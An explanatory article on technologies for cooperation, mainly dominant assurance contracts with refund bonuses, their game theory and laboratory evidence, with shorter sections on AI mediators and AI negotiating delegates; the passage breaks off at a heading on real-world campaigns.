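# Technologies for cooperation: assurance contracts, AI that aids deliberation, and AI negotiating delegates

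## What stops people from cooperating, and which tools are proposed?

Technologies for cooperation are contracts, procedures and computer systems that help people reach outcomes they all prefer to what they would get by acting separately. The group may be neighbours who want a street lamp or countries that want cleaner air. These tools include assurance contracts, pledges that bind only once enough people have signed up or enough money has been pledged; AI mediators, which help a group find a statement or deal its members can agree on; and AI delegates, which bargain on behalf of one person or organization. Economists have discussed assurance contracts since the 1970s. The AI tools are much newer and mostly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most evidence on how well these tools work comes from laboratories and small pilots with little at stake.

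### A village and its dike

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) starts with the example of a plain that is about to flood. A dike must be six feet high to hold back the river, and any work on a lower one is wasted.

Suppose the village has 100 households and a flood would cost each of them 900 coins. The dike needs the labour of 80 households, and the work costs each of those 500 coins. Protection is then worth 90,000 coins to the village and the labour costs 40,000, which leaves a joint surplus of 50,000. The joint surplus is the total gain that all parties to a deal make compared with having no deal. It doesn't determine how that gain is divided. Here, each of the 80 households that dig gains 400 coins, and each of the 20 that stay at home gains 900.

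The dike is a public good, something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay for it. Free riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to pay, and the temptation is easy to see from inside one household. If enough others dig, the household saves 500 coins by staying at home. If too few dig, its work would be lost, so it again saves 500 coins by staying at home. Game theorists call a choice that is best whatever the others do a dominant strategy. (Strictly, there is an exception here. If exactly 79 others dig, the household's own labour decides the matter and digging pays. But nobody in a large village can count on being the eightieth, and Tabarrok's simplified version leaves the case out.)

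If every household reasons like this, nobody digs. That is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. A household that dug alone would lose 500 coins, and the flood would come anyway. So an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Exactly 80 households digging is also an equilibrium, but the village has no obvious way to settle which 80. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that the village where nobody digs has a free rider problem but no free riders, because there is no dike to benefit from.

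Half of the household's reasoning has nothing to do with selfishness. Tabarrok asks the reader to suppose that no villager would ever knowingly free ride, but that none of them knows this about the others. Each household will then dig only if it expects enough others to dig, since even a scrupulous person does not want to waste effort on a lost cause. This reluctance to contribute when too few others might join is called the assurance problem. In the invented village, a household that counts a free ride as worth nothing gains 400 coins by digging if enough others turn up and loses 500 if they don't, so it should dig only if it thinks the chance of success is above five in nine. If the households all think the chance is lower, none of them digs and the village floods, even though none of them would knowingly free ride.

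A village may fail to cooperate because people doubt that others will do their share, or because they want to benefit without working. Reassuring them that everyone else will come solves only the first problem. It gives a free rider another reason to stay home, because the work will get done without him.

### Hidden values and broken promises

Suppose the dike has to cross a strip of the miller's land. He would sell it for as little as 2,000 coins and the village would pay up to 6,000, so any price in between leaves both better off. But each side's limit is private information, known only to itself. The miller has reason to exaggerate how much he values the land, and the village has reason to exaggerate how easily it could build elsewhere. If both overdo it, the sale falls through and they lose a joint surplus of 4,000 coins. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms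 for Bilateral Trading* that when the two sides' possible values overlap, no voluntary bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile sale without outside money.

Households have the same incentive when the village asks what the dike is worth to each of them so that it can divide the bill. Paul Samuelson, who gave the theory of public goods its modern form in 1954, thought it "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted by Tabarrok in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, 2026). Samuelson concluded that no decentralised pricing system could determine the right amount of such goods.

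Even if the village overcomes these obstacles and 80 households agree to dig in the spring, some may not come. The assurance problem is about whether enough people will join, while distrust about compliance is about whether those who joined will do what they promised. Such distrust can prevent a deal even when everyone likes its terms. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if neither did. The players already know everything about the game, so more talk doesn't help. A conditional commitment would help, meaning a binding promise by one player to cooperate if and only if the other does, because the other player then does best by cooperating too.

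Dafoe and colleagues also cite an argument from political science that rational parties fail to cooperate only when they have a problem of information or a problem of commitment. This division is a little rough when applied to the village's troubles, but it is useful. Private information is plainly a problem of information, and the assurance problem mostly is too. Free riding and distrust are problems of commitment. The two kinds overlap in practice, as Dafoe and colleagues concede, and a remedy for one can sometimes replace a remedy for the other.

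Talking, searching and drafting also take time and effort. Even villagers with nothing to hide have to agree on a route for the dike, and a household that wants the dike may want it to run past someone else's orchard. A hundred households form 4,950 pairs that might need to talk, and a thousand form 499,500. David Hume wrote in 1739 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because they easily know each other's minds and each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people, he wrote, have trouble even designing such a scheme, and more trouble carrying it out while each tries to "lay the whole burden on others".

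People do sometimes cooperate despite the temptation to free ride, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the older remedies. Thomas Hobbes proposed a state that punishes those who don't do their part, which works but costs money in policing. Mancur Olson, who wrote the first book-length study of free riding in 1965, pointed to private benefits that come with contributing, such as the cheap insurance that some unions offer their members. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined how groups have managed shared resources with neither state regulation nor private ownership. People in such groups cooperate partly because they want to be well thought of, but experiments suggest that this motive weakens as the group grows. New tools are therefore probably most useful where a group is large or scattered, or where the parties have no common authority.

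### What each tool could fix

An assurance contract addresses the assurance problem directly. The villagers sign a pledge to dig that binds only if 80 of them sign, so nobody risks digging alone. The idea grew out of work by Amartya Sen, who in 1967 drew attention to the two separate problems in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The economist E. R. Brubaker was an early proponent of such contracts in 1975. The basic version does little to prevent free riding, since a household can still hope that 80 others will sign without it.

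Tabarrok added the refund bonus, an extra payment that people who pledged receive only if the target is missed. A dominant assurance contract is an assurance contract whose refund bonus is designed to make pledging each person's best choice whatever the others do. If it works as designed, it also deals with free riding. Tabarrok concentrates on goods such as bridges and lighthouses, where an outsider can estimate the right size without asking people what they would pay, so he largely sets aside the problem that Samuelson thought decisive. He also assumes that somebody enforces the contract, so his proposal does not help people who have no enforcer and don't trust each other to honor a signed agreement.

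An AI mediator serves all parties at once by drafting shared statements or proposing deals. It might question each household in private and then write a group statement, which is meant to win the endorsement of as many members as possible. Some versions also use AI representatives, each of which states one person's views in the discussion on that person's behalf. Mediation by AI reduces the time and effort people spend talking, because a machine can hold a hundred conversations at once. It might also ease the assurance problem by showing the village that 85 households would dig if the others did. But telling a mediator that one would dig is not binding, so a free rider will say it too. Villagers may confide more in a neutral machine than in the miller, but those who benefit from shading the truth still have a reason to do it. Even if everyone endorses a statement, that doesn't ensure that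 anyone will dig.

An AI delegate bargains for one principal, the person or body it acts for. The village and the miller would each instruct their own delegate, and the two delegates would trade offers. Delegates are most appealing when a deal has many parts. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) gives the examples of talks over patent portfolios, labour contracts that set benefits and working conditions along with wages, and international agreements on several connected policies. People who are tired and short of time will miss good packages that a machine could find. For example, the miller might take less money if the village also mended his weir. Faster bargaining doesn't remove private information, however. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result concerns the rules and the incentives, so it holds whether people or machines make the offers. Delegates also don't reduce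 distrust about compliance, and they add a new worry about whether the delegate really serves its principal.

Both AI tools mainly help people get information and reduce the time and effort that discussion takes. An assurance contract helps people commit to cooperating, but only if something outside the contract makes them keep their word.

### Where the programme comes from

The AI half of this programme took its name and much of its vocabulary from a 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues, who were mostly at DeepMind, with others at Oxford and the University of Waterloo. They argued that AI research had put great effort into making individual systems more capable and too little into helping people and machines cooperate. Their evidence included a rough count of citations to research on several interacting agents. In machine-learning papers, around 10–15% of these citations were to work on pure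 conflict, such as chess and poker, compared with 2% in economics papers. Yet pure conflict is rare, because the parties to nearly every real dispute have some interests in common and can gain from a deal.

The paper divided the abilities needed for cooperation into four kinds: understanding other parties, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions (anything from a custom to a court). It also separated cooperative AI from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue its user's goals. Alignment concerns one person and one machine, while cooperative AI concerns several people, or several machines with different principals, whose interests all count. An AI delegate needs both, because it has to serve its principal's interests and still be able to strike a deal with somebody else's delegate.

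The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this research, now has a grant area for tools that help humans cooperate with each other. *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* sets out the conditions. A tool has to act directly on the mixture of shared and conflicting interests, so making communication easier is not enough, and the Foundation warns that most text summarisers and chatbots will not qualify. The problem should also be serious, such as climate change, armed conflict, large-scale democratic policymaking, or the design of institutions for a society full of AI agents. Self-driving cars, one of the two examples Dafoe and colleagues used to introduce the field, are now out of scope unless they serve as a test case for something larger. The Foundation encourages applicants to compare their results with what people manage without the tool.

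The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI-Facilitated Human Cooperation*, a write-up of a 2025 retreat, describes a hoped-for future in which governments respond to pressing needs within days and policies regularly win the approval of a supermajority. The participants wanted to move gradually, starting where the stakes are low, and named California, Taiwan and Estonia as places for pilots.

The most detailed list of things to build comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle the arrival of advanced AI. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduced a series on AI tools for reasoning and coordination. In April 2026 it followed this with sketches of coordination technologies by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Oly Sourbut, Lizka Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar. The sketches describe six technologies: fast facilitation of group decisions, automated negotiation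 between AI delegates, cheap AI arbitration of disputes, background networking that introduces people who would gain from meeting, AI checks of institutions' public claims against their internal records, and confidential monitoring of whether parties keep a deal. They also describe two supporting technologies: AI delegates that learn what those they represent want, and "charter tech", which forecasts the effects of an institution's rules. They mention assurance contracts only briefly, as a possible way to fund the networking.

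Forethought is interested in coordination because of the development of AI itself. It thinks better coordination might be close to necessary for a safe transition to more powerful systems. Otherwise, it expects competition to push developers to race ahead and raise the risk for everybody. Better coordination would let developers choose to be cautious, if that is best for them collectively.

How much the tools could help with such a race depends on which of the village's problems the developers have. If each would gladly slow down provided that the others did, they have an assurance problem, and credibly learning this about each other might largely solve it. If each would prefer to keep going while the others wait, they need a binding agreement and a way to check that everyone keeps it. Confidential monitoring would provide that check, but Forethought puts it last of its six technologies,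 which it orders roughly from most to least achievable today.

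## How does an assurance contract work?

An assurance contract changes what happens to people who sign up if too few others join them. Tabarrok shows the effect with three payoff tables for the villagers and their dike, which the table below combines. Each payoff is how well off one villager ends up, in arbitrary units. The other villagers count as a single player who either contributes or refuses.

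| Arrangement | The villager | Others refuse | Others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | refuses | 0 | 950 |
| | contributes | −100 | 900 |
| Work starts if enough people sign | refuses | 0 | 950 |
| | contributes | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs | refuses | 0 | 0 |
| | contributes | 0 | 900 |

Without a contract, the villager is better off refusing, by 100 if the others also refuse and by 50 if they contribute. Suppose the mayor calls volunteers to the town hall and promises that work will start only if enough of them come to raise the dike to six feet. Volunteering when too few others do now yields 0 instead of −100, because no effort is wasted, and this removes the assurance problem. But a villager who expects the others to come still gains 50 by staying at home. People who would be ashamed to free ride, or who fear their neighbours' criticism, may come anyway,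 but purely selfish people won't.

In the mayor's last scheme, work starts only if everyone in town agrees. A villager can no longer get 950 by refusing, because the dike isn't built if anyone refuses. If everyone else signs, a villager gets 900 by signing and nothing by refusing, so everyone contributing is an equilibrium even among selfish people. Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed contracts of this type in 1984, and in 1989 Bagnoli and Lipman extended the analysis to contributions of any size.

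It is also an equilibrium for everyone to refuse, because one signature changes nothing if nobody else signs. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria in a town of 25 people, and only one of them produces a dike. (His count is 25 too high because it includes the cases with a single holdout, who would gain by signing.) If signing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, the only equilibria left are that everyone signs or nobody does. Pessimism then becomes self-fulfilling, because a villager who expects a neighbour to refuse won't bother to walk, which gives the neighbour a reason to refuse as well.

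Crowdfunding sites use the same contract for money. Kickstarter returns all pledges if a project misses its target, while Indiegogo has let fundraisers keep whatever comes in (Rouault and Zoroğlu, 2025, *Designing Rebate Rules in Public Goods Provision*). But a money-back guarantee doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) point out in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* that if the other pledges are so low that no single person would want to cover the gap, nobody gains by pledging more.

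### A payment for failure

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract gets rid of the bad equilibrium by adding a refund bonus. An entrepreneur makes the same offer to each of N people. If fewer than K people accept, the entrepreneur pays F to everyone who accepted. If K or more accept, everyone who accepted pays the entrepreneur S, and the entrepreneur produces the good. The good costs C in total and is worth V to each of the N people, including those who refused.

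Suppose K equals N, so that everyone has to accept, and S is lower than V. If all the others accept, a person gets V − S by accepting and nothing by refusing, because a single refusal stops the project. If anyone else refuses, a person gets F by accepting and nothing by refusing. Since V − S and F are both positive, accepting is each person's best choice whatever the others do.

*The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* (2023), a post by moyamo on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with ten villagers on an unpaved street. A builder named Bob will pave it for $90, and the paving is worth $15 to each villager. Taking part costs each villager $1 in time and fees. Bob charges each villager $9, requires all ten to sign, and promises each signer a refund bonus of $2 if anyone refuses. A villager who signs gains 15 − 9 − 1 = $5 if the other nine sign and 2 − 1 = $1 if any of them refuses,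 while a villager who refuses gains nothing.

Without the bonus, a villager who signed would lose $1 whenever somebody else refused, and everyone refusing would again be an equilibrium. The bonus therefore has to be larger than the cost of taking part, but beyond that its size makes no difference here. If everyone acts as the theory predicts, Bob never pays it. Tabarrok compares this with deposit insurance, which removes savers' reason to start a bank run by promising to repay them if one happens. Bob could lose at most $18 in bonuses, if nine villagers signed and one refused.

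Signing would still be the best choice at any price below $14. A builder without competitors could charge nearly that much and keep almost all of the $50 joint surplus. Tabarrok expects competition to push the price down towards C/N, which is $9 here, because offering a contract costs very little and a rival can always undercut. The villagers would still have to coordinate a little to choose between builders.

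In this example, free riding is impossible because Bob requires all ten signatures, and this would be true even without the bonus. The bonus only removes the fear of signing in vain.

### When the contract doesn't need everyone

Requiring everyone to sign is risky. Suppose one of the ten villagers values the road at only $8. That villager won't pay $9 for it, so the contract fails and Bob owes the other nine $2 each, even though the road is worth $143 to the village and costs $90.

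Bob could guard against this by asking for nine signatures at $10 each, but then free riding returns. Take the original ten villagers, who all value the road at $15. A villager who expects the nine others to sign gains $15 by refusing and only $4 by signing, so signing is no longer the best choice in every case.

The bonus still helps, because a lone signer would make $1, so everyone refusing to sign is not an equilibrium. If every villager makes a definite choice rather than choosing at random, the only equilibria are those in which exactly nine sign and the village gets its road. There are ten of these, one for each villager who might stay out, and every villager would prefer to be the one who does.

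If the villagers can't settle who it will be, each may decide at random whether to sign. In one equilibrium, each villager signs with a probability of about 82%, and at least nine sign only about 44% of the time. Tabarrok mentions equilibria with random choices in a note but sets them aside, because they never arise once his entrepreneur has chosen the terms. In this part of his model, the entrepreneur knows what the good is worth to everyone and can safely require every signature, which a real fundraiser usually can't do.

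None of this applies if the entrepreneur can exclude people who don't pay. If only signers may cross a bridge, for example, someone who refuses to sign gets nothing whether the contract succeeds or fails, so accepting is the best choice at any threshold.

### When people's values are private

Bob has to know the least that anyone would pay in order to set a price that everyone will accept. Tabarrok's second model drops the assumption that he knows this. Each person's value lies between 0 and 1 and is private, although everyone knows how common each value is in the population.

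People now have to weigh probabilities. Let X be the number of other people who accept. Jessica Taylor (2023), in *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, writes the expected gain from accepting rather than refusing as

P(X = K − 1) × V + F − P(X ≥ K − 1) × (F + S)

The first term covers the case in which exactly K − 1 others accept. The person is then pivotal: the project succeeds if they accept and fails if they refuse. In every other case their signature has no effect on whether the good is produced, so V drops out. The remaining terms cover only the bonus if the contract fails and the price if it succeeds. Since the gain from accepting rises with V, each person accepts if the good is worth more to them than some cut-off V* and otherwise refuses.

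Tabarrok then looks for the terms that maximize the entrepreneur's expected profit. This profit is V* × K × P(exactly K people accept) − C × P(success). So the entrepreneur makes money only because signers might be pivotal. A pivotal person has to pay to get the good, as with a private purchase.

In his main example, all values between 0 and 1 are equally common and the cost C is zero. The most profitable cut-off is then about 1/2, and the best threshold is about half the group. Each person accepts with probability 1/2, so enough people sign for the entrepreneur to provide the good only about half the time.

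That is a poor result for a good that costs nothing and that practically everyone wants. These contracts can do better, though. Tabarrok's entrepreneur is maximising profit and accepts frequent failure in exchange for a higher price, whereas a charity that wanted only to cover its costs would choose less demanding terms. Tabarrok finds that when the good has a positive cost, the best cut-off and the best threshold both rise.

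The contract is more likely to succeed when people value the good more similarly. Tabarrok's other example has 100 people whose values cluster around 1/2 in a bell curve. The entrepreneur then does best by requiring all 100 to accept, with a cut-off of 0.243. Tabarrok puts the chance of success above 99%, but this looks too high. He calls the spread of 1/12 a variance, but his results fit only if it is a standard deviation. Each person then has a 99.9% chance of accepting, so all 100 accept about 90% of the time.

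### How much money can it raise?

Taylor found that in the example with equally common values, expected profit grows only with the square root of the group's size. Tabarrok wrote that it grows in proportion to the size, but his own profit formula supports Taylor's result. A larger group has more people to charge, but each of them is less likely to be pivotal. The chance that exactly half the group accepts is about 8% with 100 people and 4% with 400. Quadrupling the group therefore only doubles the expected profit, from about 2 to about 4, while the total value of the good rises from 50 to 200. With a million people, the entrepreneur could expect a profit of about 200 from a good worth 500,000.

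Taylor later found an existing theorem that sets the same square-root limit under some assumptions, so the problem is probably not specific to Tabarrok's contract. The limit doesn't apply if everyone is known to value the good at or above some positive amount. When values range from $1 to $2, the entrepreneur can charge $0.999, require every signature, and collect almost a dollar per person from a group of any size. But in a large group, someone will probably be indifferent to the good or miss the offer.

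In 2026 Tabarrok was still arguing on Marginal Revolution that refund bonuses challenge Samuelson's pessimism about public goods. They work well for a small group, or for one whose values an organiser can estimate well. But Taylor's result implies that much of that pessimism is still justified for a large public whose private values vary widely.

The bonus in this example is also worryingly large. With 101 people and a price of 0.50, a bonus of about 0.50 produces the most profitable cut-off. The entrepreneur then has a roughly even chance of collecting about 27 or paying out about 23, for an average gain of 2. A contract with no bonus and a price of about 0.07 would earn the same average with no risk of loss, if people used the same cut-off. More generally, Lattimer and Zubrickas (2023) found in *Refund bonuses and revenue equivalence* that refund bonuses don't affect a developer's expected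 revenue when information is imperfect.

The proviso about the cut-off is the reason to offer a bonus. Without one, the people in this example might all refuse because they expect everyone else to refuse, and the entrepreneur would earn nothing. Cason and colleagues prove that a suitable bonus, either fixed or proportional to the pledge, rules out every equilibrium in which the project has no chance of succeeding. Campaigns can still fail with a bonus, because many equilibria remain and people may not coordinate on one of them.

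### Letting people choose their own pledge

A single price works badly when some people want the good much more than others. *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) proposes a version in which people pledge as much as they like. The organiser sets aside a pool of money, B. If the pledges fall short of the target, everyone gets their pledge back plus a bonus from the pool in proportion to their pledge, so someone who pledged a tenth of the total gets a bonus of a tenth of B.

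Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding*, argue that pledges will exactly meet the target in equilibrium, as long as the good is worth more than it costs. If pledges fell short of the target, at least one person would be pledging less than the good was worth to them, and could claim a bigger share of the bonus pool by pledging slightly more. If pledges exceeded the target, any contributor could pledge slightly less and still get the good.

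The bonus pool, B, can't be too large, or people would prefer the campaign to fail. Suppose pledges have just reached the target, H. Someone who values the good at V and pledged x will keep that pledge only if their gain, V − x, is at least as large as the bonus they could get by making the campaign fall just short, which is about (x/H) × B. So nobody will pledge more than the fraction H/(H + B) of their value. Pledges can therefore add up to H only if B is no larger than the total value of the good minus its cost. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) gives the same condition for the good always to be provided in equilibrium.

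If we ignore the $1 cost of taking part, Bob's road is worth $150 in total and costs $90, so the pool can be as large as $60. With a $60 pool there is only one equilibrium, in which each villager pledges 60% of what the road is worth to them. Someone who values it at $15 pays $9. In a village with the same total but more varied tastes, someone who values it at $25 would pay $15 and someone who values it at $5 would pay $3. Economists call these charges Lindahl prices, because they are in proportion to what each person gains. The organiser can arrive at them without asking the villagers what the road is worth to them.

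However, the organiser needs to know what the project is worth to the village as a whole. Cason and colleagues note that when people value the project differently, Zubrickas's result holds only if the total value is certain. A pool of two-thirds of the project's cost is also a lot of money to put at risk. A smaller pool allows more equilibria, which differ in how much each person pays.

Contributors also have little reason to pledge early, because most crowdfunding sites show a running total and Zubrickas's bonus is the same for early and late pledges. Damle and colleagues call the resulting rush at the deadline a race condition and expect it to make projects fail in practice. They propose a bonus that shrinks the later a pledge arrives. Cason and colleagues tested a simpler solution in the laboratory, in which only pledges made in the first half of the campaign earn a bonus.

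### Who puts up the bonus?

Somebody has to risk the bonus money before the campaign begins, and Cason and colleagues accept that fundraisers may be reluctant to do it. (Quadratic funding, a scheme by Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl that Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* contrasts with Tabarrok's, also needs outside money, but it has no threshold: a sponsor tops up donations by a formula that favours projects with many small donors.)

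If a crowdfunding site paid the bonuses, a swindler could launch a project that nobody wanted, have a friend pledge to it, and split the friend's bonus when it failed. Making fundraisers pay the bonuses prevents this. Offering a bonus may also be evidence that a project is strong, since a fundraiser with a weak project is more likely to have to pay and so has more reason not to offer one. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) describes a later experiment by Cason and others, designed around this idea, in which inventors could promise a $1 bonus to an investor who turned out to be their invention's only backer.

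But fundraisers who pay the bonuses themselves have a reason to cheat when they are just short of the target. Arjun Panickssery, a blogger, offered to review a book by Steven Pinker if ten people sent him $20 each, and to send back $25 apiece if fewer did. Nine people paid, so he lost $45. A less honest writer could have had a friend send the tenth payment and kept the other $180 in return for writing the review. Cason and colleagues say the effect of bonuses on fundraisers' honesty needs more research.

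A fundraiser might also refuse to pay the bonus if the campaign fails. Tabarrok assumes the contract will be enforced, and compares the bonus to lottery prizes, which organisers pay even though they have already sold the tickets. Damle and colleagues would use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes the payments automatically.

### Pledging in the hope of failure

Panickssery suspected that some of his nine backers had pledged for the novelty, or were betting that he would miss the target. Someone with no interest in the review would profit on average if the chance of success, counting their own pledge, was below F/(F + S), where F is the bonus and S is the price. With a $5 bonus and a $20 price, that threshold is one in five. People who only want the bonus will therefore pledge to campaigns that look likely to fail.

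Bonus hunting limits itself to some extent. Every bonus hunter's pledge brings the campaign closer to success, and if too many people do it, they will all have to pay for something they don't want. But their pledges still make it harder to see how much real support a project has, cost honest fundraisers money, and could get a useless project funded.

A project can also harm some of the people it affects, but Tabarrok's model assumes that nobody values the good at less than zero. In *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs*, Damle, Moti and colleagues (2019) propose holding two collections for a project such as a rubbish dump, one for it and one against it, each with its own target. Whichever collection reaches its target first determines whether the dump is built, and contributors to the other collection get their money back with a bonus.

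The proof that people will then pledge on the side they really favour holds only if everyone thinks the dump has an even chance of going ahead. Opponents also have to pay to keep the dump away, which seems a lot to ask of people who would gain nothing from the dump.

### Setting the price

Most of these difficulties get worse when the organiser misjudges what people will pay. If the price is too high, the campaign fails and the organiser owes bonuses. If the threshold is too low, people can free ride again. Advocates of refund bonuses have suggested first running a prediction market, in which people bet on whether a campaign would reach a given target, and launching only if the odds look good. That would help only if enough well-informed people placed bets, even on a project as small as a village road.

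When a campaign fails, the organiser still learns exactly who valued the good above the cut-off, because those people accepted. Tabarrok suggests that the organiser could use this information in a second offer, though he leaves open what would happen to the first offer once people expected a second. Someone who expected a cheaper second offer might well turn down the first.

The organiser also has to reach the people who would benefit. Chandra, Gujar and Narahari (2016) observe in *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* that earlier refund-bonus schemes secure funding only if the people who have heard of the campaign value the good enough. Their own design rewards contributors for referring others by letting them pay less in equilibrium.

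## Do assurance contracts raise more money for public goods?

In laboratory experiments, groups usually fund more projects when the organiser promises contributors a bonus, not just a refund, if a project misses its funding target. There is little evidence from real campaigns, and so far it doesn't show the same gain.

Cason and colleagues ran the main experiment at Purdue University with 280 undergraduates in groups of ten. In each round, every student privately learned what a project would be worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100 experimental dollars, with 50 experimental dollars worth one real dollar. The group then had two minutes to pledge a total of 300 experimental dollars. If pledges reached that total, every member received their full value, including those who had pledged nothing. Students could pledge as often as they liked but couldn't take a pledge back, and their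 screens showed each pledge as it came in. Two projects were always open at once, with different bonus rules.

The average project was worth 600 to the group, twice its cost, and no project was worth less than 469, so the group missed a net gain whenever a project went unfunded.

Cason and colleagues compared three rules for failed projects. The first returned students' pledges. The second also paid a 20% bonus on all pledges, and the third limited that bonus to pledges made in the first minute. The table gives amounts in experimental dollars.

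| | Refund only | Bonus on all pledges | Bonus on early pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average pledged after one minute | 164 | 165 | 234 |
| Average bonus cost per campaign | none | 21 | 13 |
| Fundraiser's average return if the project costs 273 | 15 | 3 | 16 |
| Fundraiser's average return if the project costs 250 | 25 | 17 | 32 |

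Both bonuses raised the success rate by more than would be likely by chance. The shortfalls suggest that the bonuses worked as the theory predicts, by ruling out equilibria in which a project has no chance of success. Among projects that failed, 22% of students had pledged nothing when there was no bonus, compared with only 8% when there was one. Failed groups without a bonus were also usually far from the target, while those with a bonus came much closer.

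### Early pledges

Without bonuses, a campaign that started slowly rarely recovered. This is a little surprising, because Cason and colleagues prove that the timing of pledges shouldn't matter to people who respond only to their payoffs. An early pledge brings the target nearer, which makes pledging the rest more attractive to others, but the person who made it has less to gain from pledging more, and the two effects cancel out. Cason and colleagues conclude that students treated early pledges as a sign of whether the others meant to cooperate. Students who saw little money come in during the first minute were less likely to pledge in the second.

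When all pledges earned a bonus, groups often made up for a slow start, but only near the deadline. Cason and colleagues recorded when each campaign's remaining gap first became small enough that a single student would have gained by covering all of it. Only 65% of campaigns without a bonus reached this point, compared with 94% of those with a bonus on all pledges. But half of that 94% reached it with ten seconds or less left, and many then failed because everyone was waiting for someone else to pay. With the early bonus, the typical campaign reached this point after 58 seconds.

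The early bonus brought in much more money in the first minute than the bonus on all pledges, but its success rate was only 6.5 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cason and colleagues had predicted no difference, since both designs rule out the hopeless equilibria. Each design also has a weakness. A bonus on all pledges lets people wait, while an early bonus gives them no extra reason to pledge in the second minute. The comparison rests on 13 groups for one design and 11 for the other, so it could have missed a real difference of moderate size.

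Success rates also fell by roughly one percentage point per round under all three rules, because students increasingly waited until the last seconds to contribute.

### Who pays when campaigns fail?

In theory, a fundraiser with a worthwhile project never has to pay the bonus. All the projects in the experiment were worthwhile, but the fundraiser still owed the bonus in 87 of 220 campaigns when it covered all pledges and in 76 of 230 when it covered early pledges. A failed campaign cost the fundraiser about 54 in the first case and 39 in the second.

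Cason and colleagues argue that bonuses can still pay for themselves, because a fundraiser who sets the target above the project's cost earns a surplus on each success. Their figures support this only for the early bonus. If the project costs 273, a fundraiser who offers a bonus on all pledges earns about a fifth as much as one who offers none. A fundraiser who offers the early bonus earns slightly more than one who offers none, and the difference is larger if the project costs 250, but both differences are within the margin of error. A fundraiser who asks for no more than the project costs has almost nothing to pay bonuses from.

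Smaller bonuses cost less, but they also seem to get fewer projects funded. Cason and colleagues tried five other designs with four groups each. With an early bonus of 10%, groups funded 49% of projects, not much more than with refunds alone. They funded 63% with a fixed bonus of 6 for anyone who pledged at least 30, and 50% when that bonus was halved to 3.

### Other laboratory results

Two earlier experiments by Cason and Zubrickas provide limited independent support. In the first, from 2017, pledges didn't build up over time. Liu, Li and Swallow (2020), in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*, summarise its result as no significant improvement over refunds alone, except in some settings and periods. The second, from 2019, used live pledging much like the later study, with a bonus on all pledges. But it supplied eight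 of the 13 groups used to calculate the 60.5% figure, so the two studies partly report the same data.

Liu and colleagues ran their own experiment at a university in the northeastern United States, with groups of five to seven students and much larger bonuses. Each group could buy up to six units of a public good, and each unit was worth less than the one before. Anyone who pledged at least a set minimum towards a unit received a bonus equal to that minimum if the unit was the first to fail.

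The bonus helped most with projects of middling value. The first unit was worth twice its cost on average, and groups bought it 80% of the time without a bonus and 95% with a bonus of 14. For the third unit, worth 1.6 times its cost, the rate rose from 13% to 45%. The fifth unit was worth only 1.2 times its cost, and even the best bonus scheme raised its rate only from zero to 5%. Four of the five bonus schemes left the provider with a loss, and the other roughly broke even.

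### When backers doubt the project

People in all these experiments knew exactly what they would gain, but real backers often don't, and a fundraiser may know that a project is worse than it looks. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested whether a refund bonus could help backers tell good projects from bad in *Signaling Quality* (2024, later published in *Management Science*).

In the experiment, 168 students took turns as inventors and investors. An invention needed $1 from each of two investors. A good invention returned $3 to each of them and a bad one returned nothing, while a dollar not invested earned a safe $1.50. The inventor knew whether the invention was good or bad. When it was bad, investors received a warning about a quarter of the time. If they received no warning, the invention was equally likely to be good or bad. In some sessions, inventors chose whether to promise $1 to anyone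 who turned out to be the only investor. In the others, the computer attached that promise to inventions at random, so it carried no information about their quality.

When inventors could choose whether to offer the bonus, they offered it for 70% of good inventions and 31% of bad ones. Investors noticed this, and good inventions were funded 46% of the time, compared with 17.5% when the computer assigned the bonuses. Bad inventions were funded about 13% of the time either way. The bonus therefore directed money towards better projects, rather than only attracting more of it.

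However, when bonuses were assigned at random, investors who had received no warning backed 59% of inventions with a bonus and 25% of those without one, even though the bonus told them nothing about quality. On average they would have earned more by keeping their dollar. A bonus can evidently tempt people into bad investments as well as good ones, and it is a helpful signal only if fundraisers can choose whether to offer it. Only investors could profit from these inventions, so the experiment had no free riders.

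### Campaigns outside the laboratory

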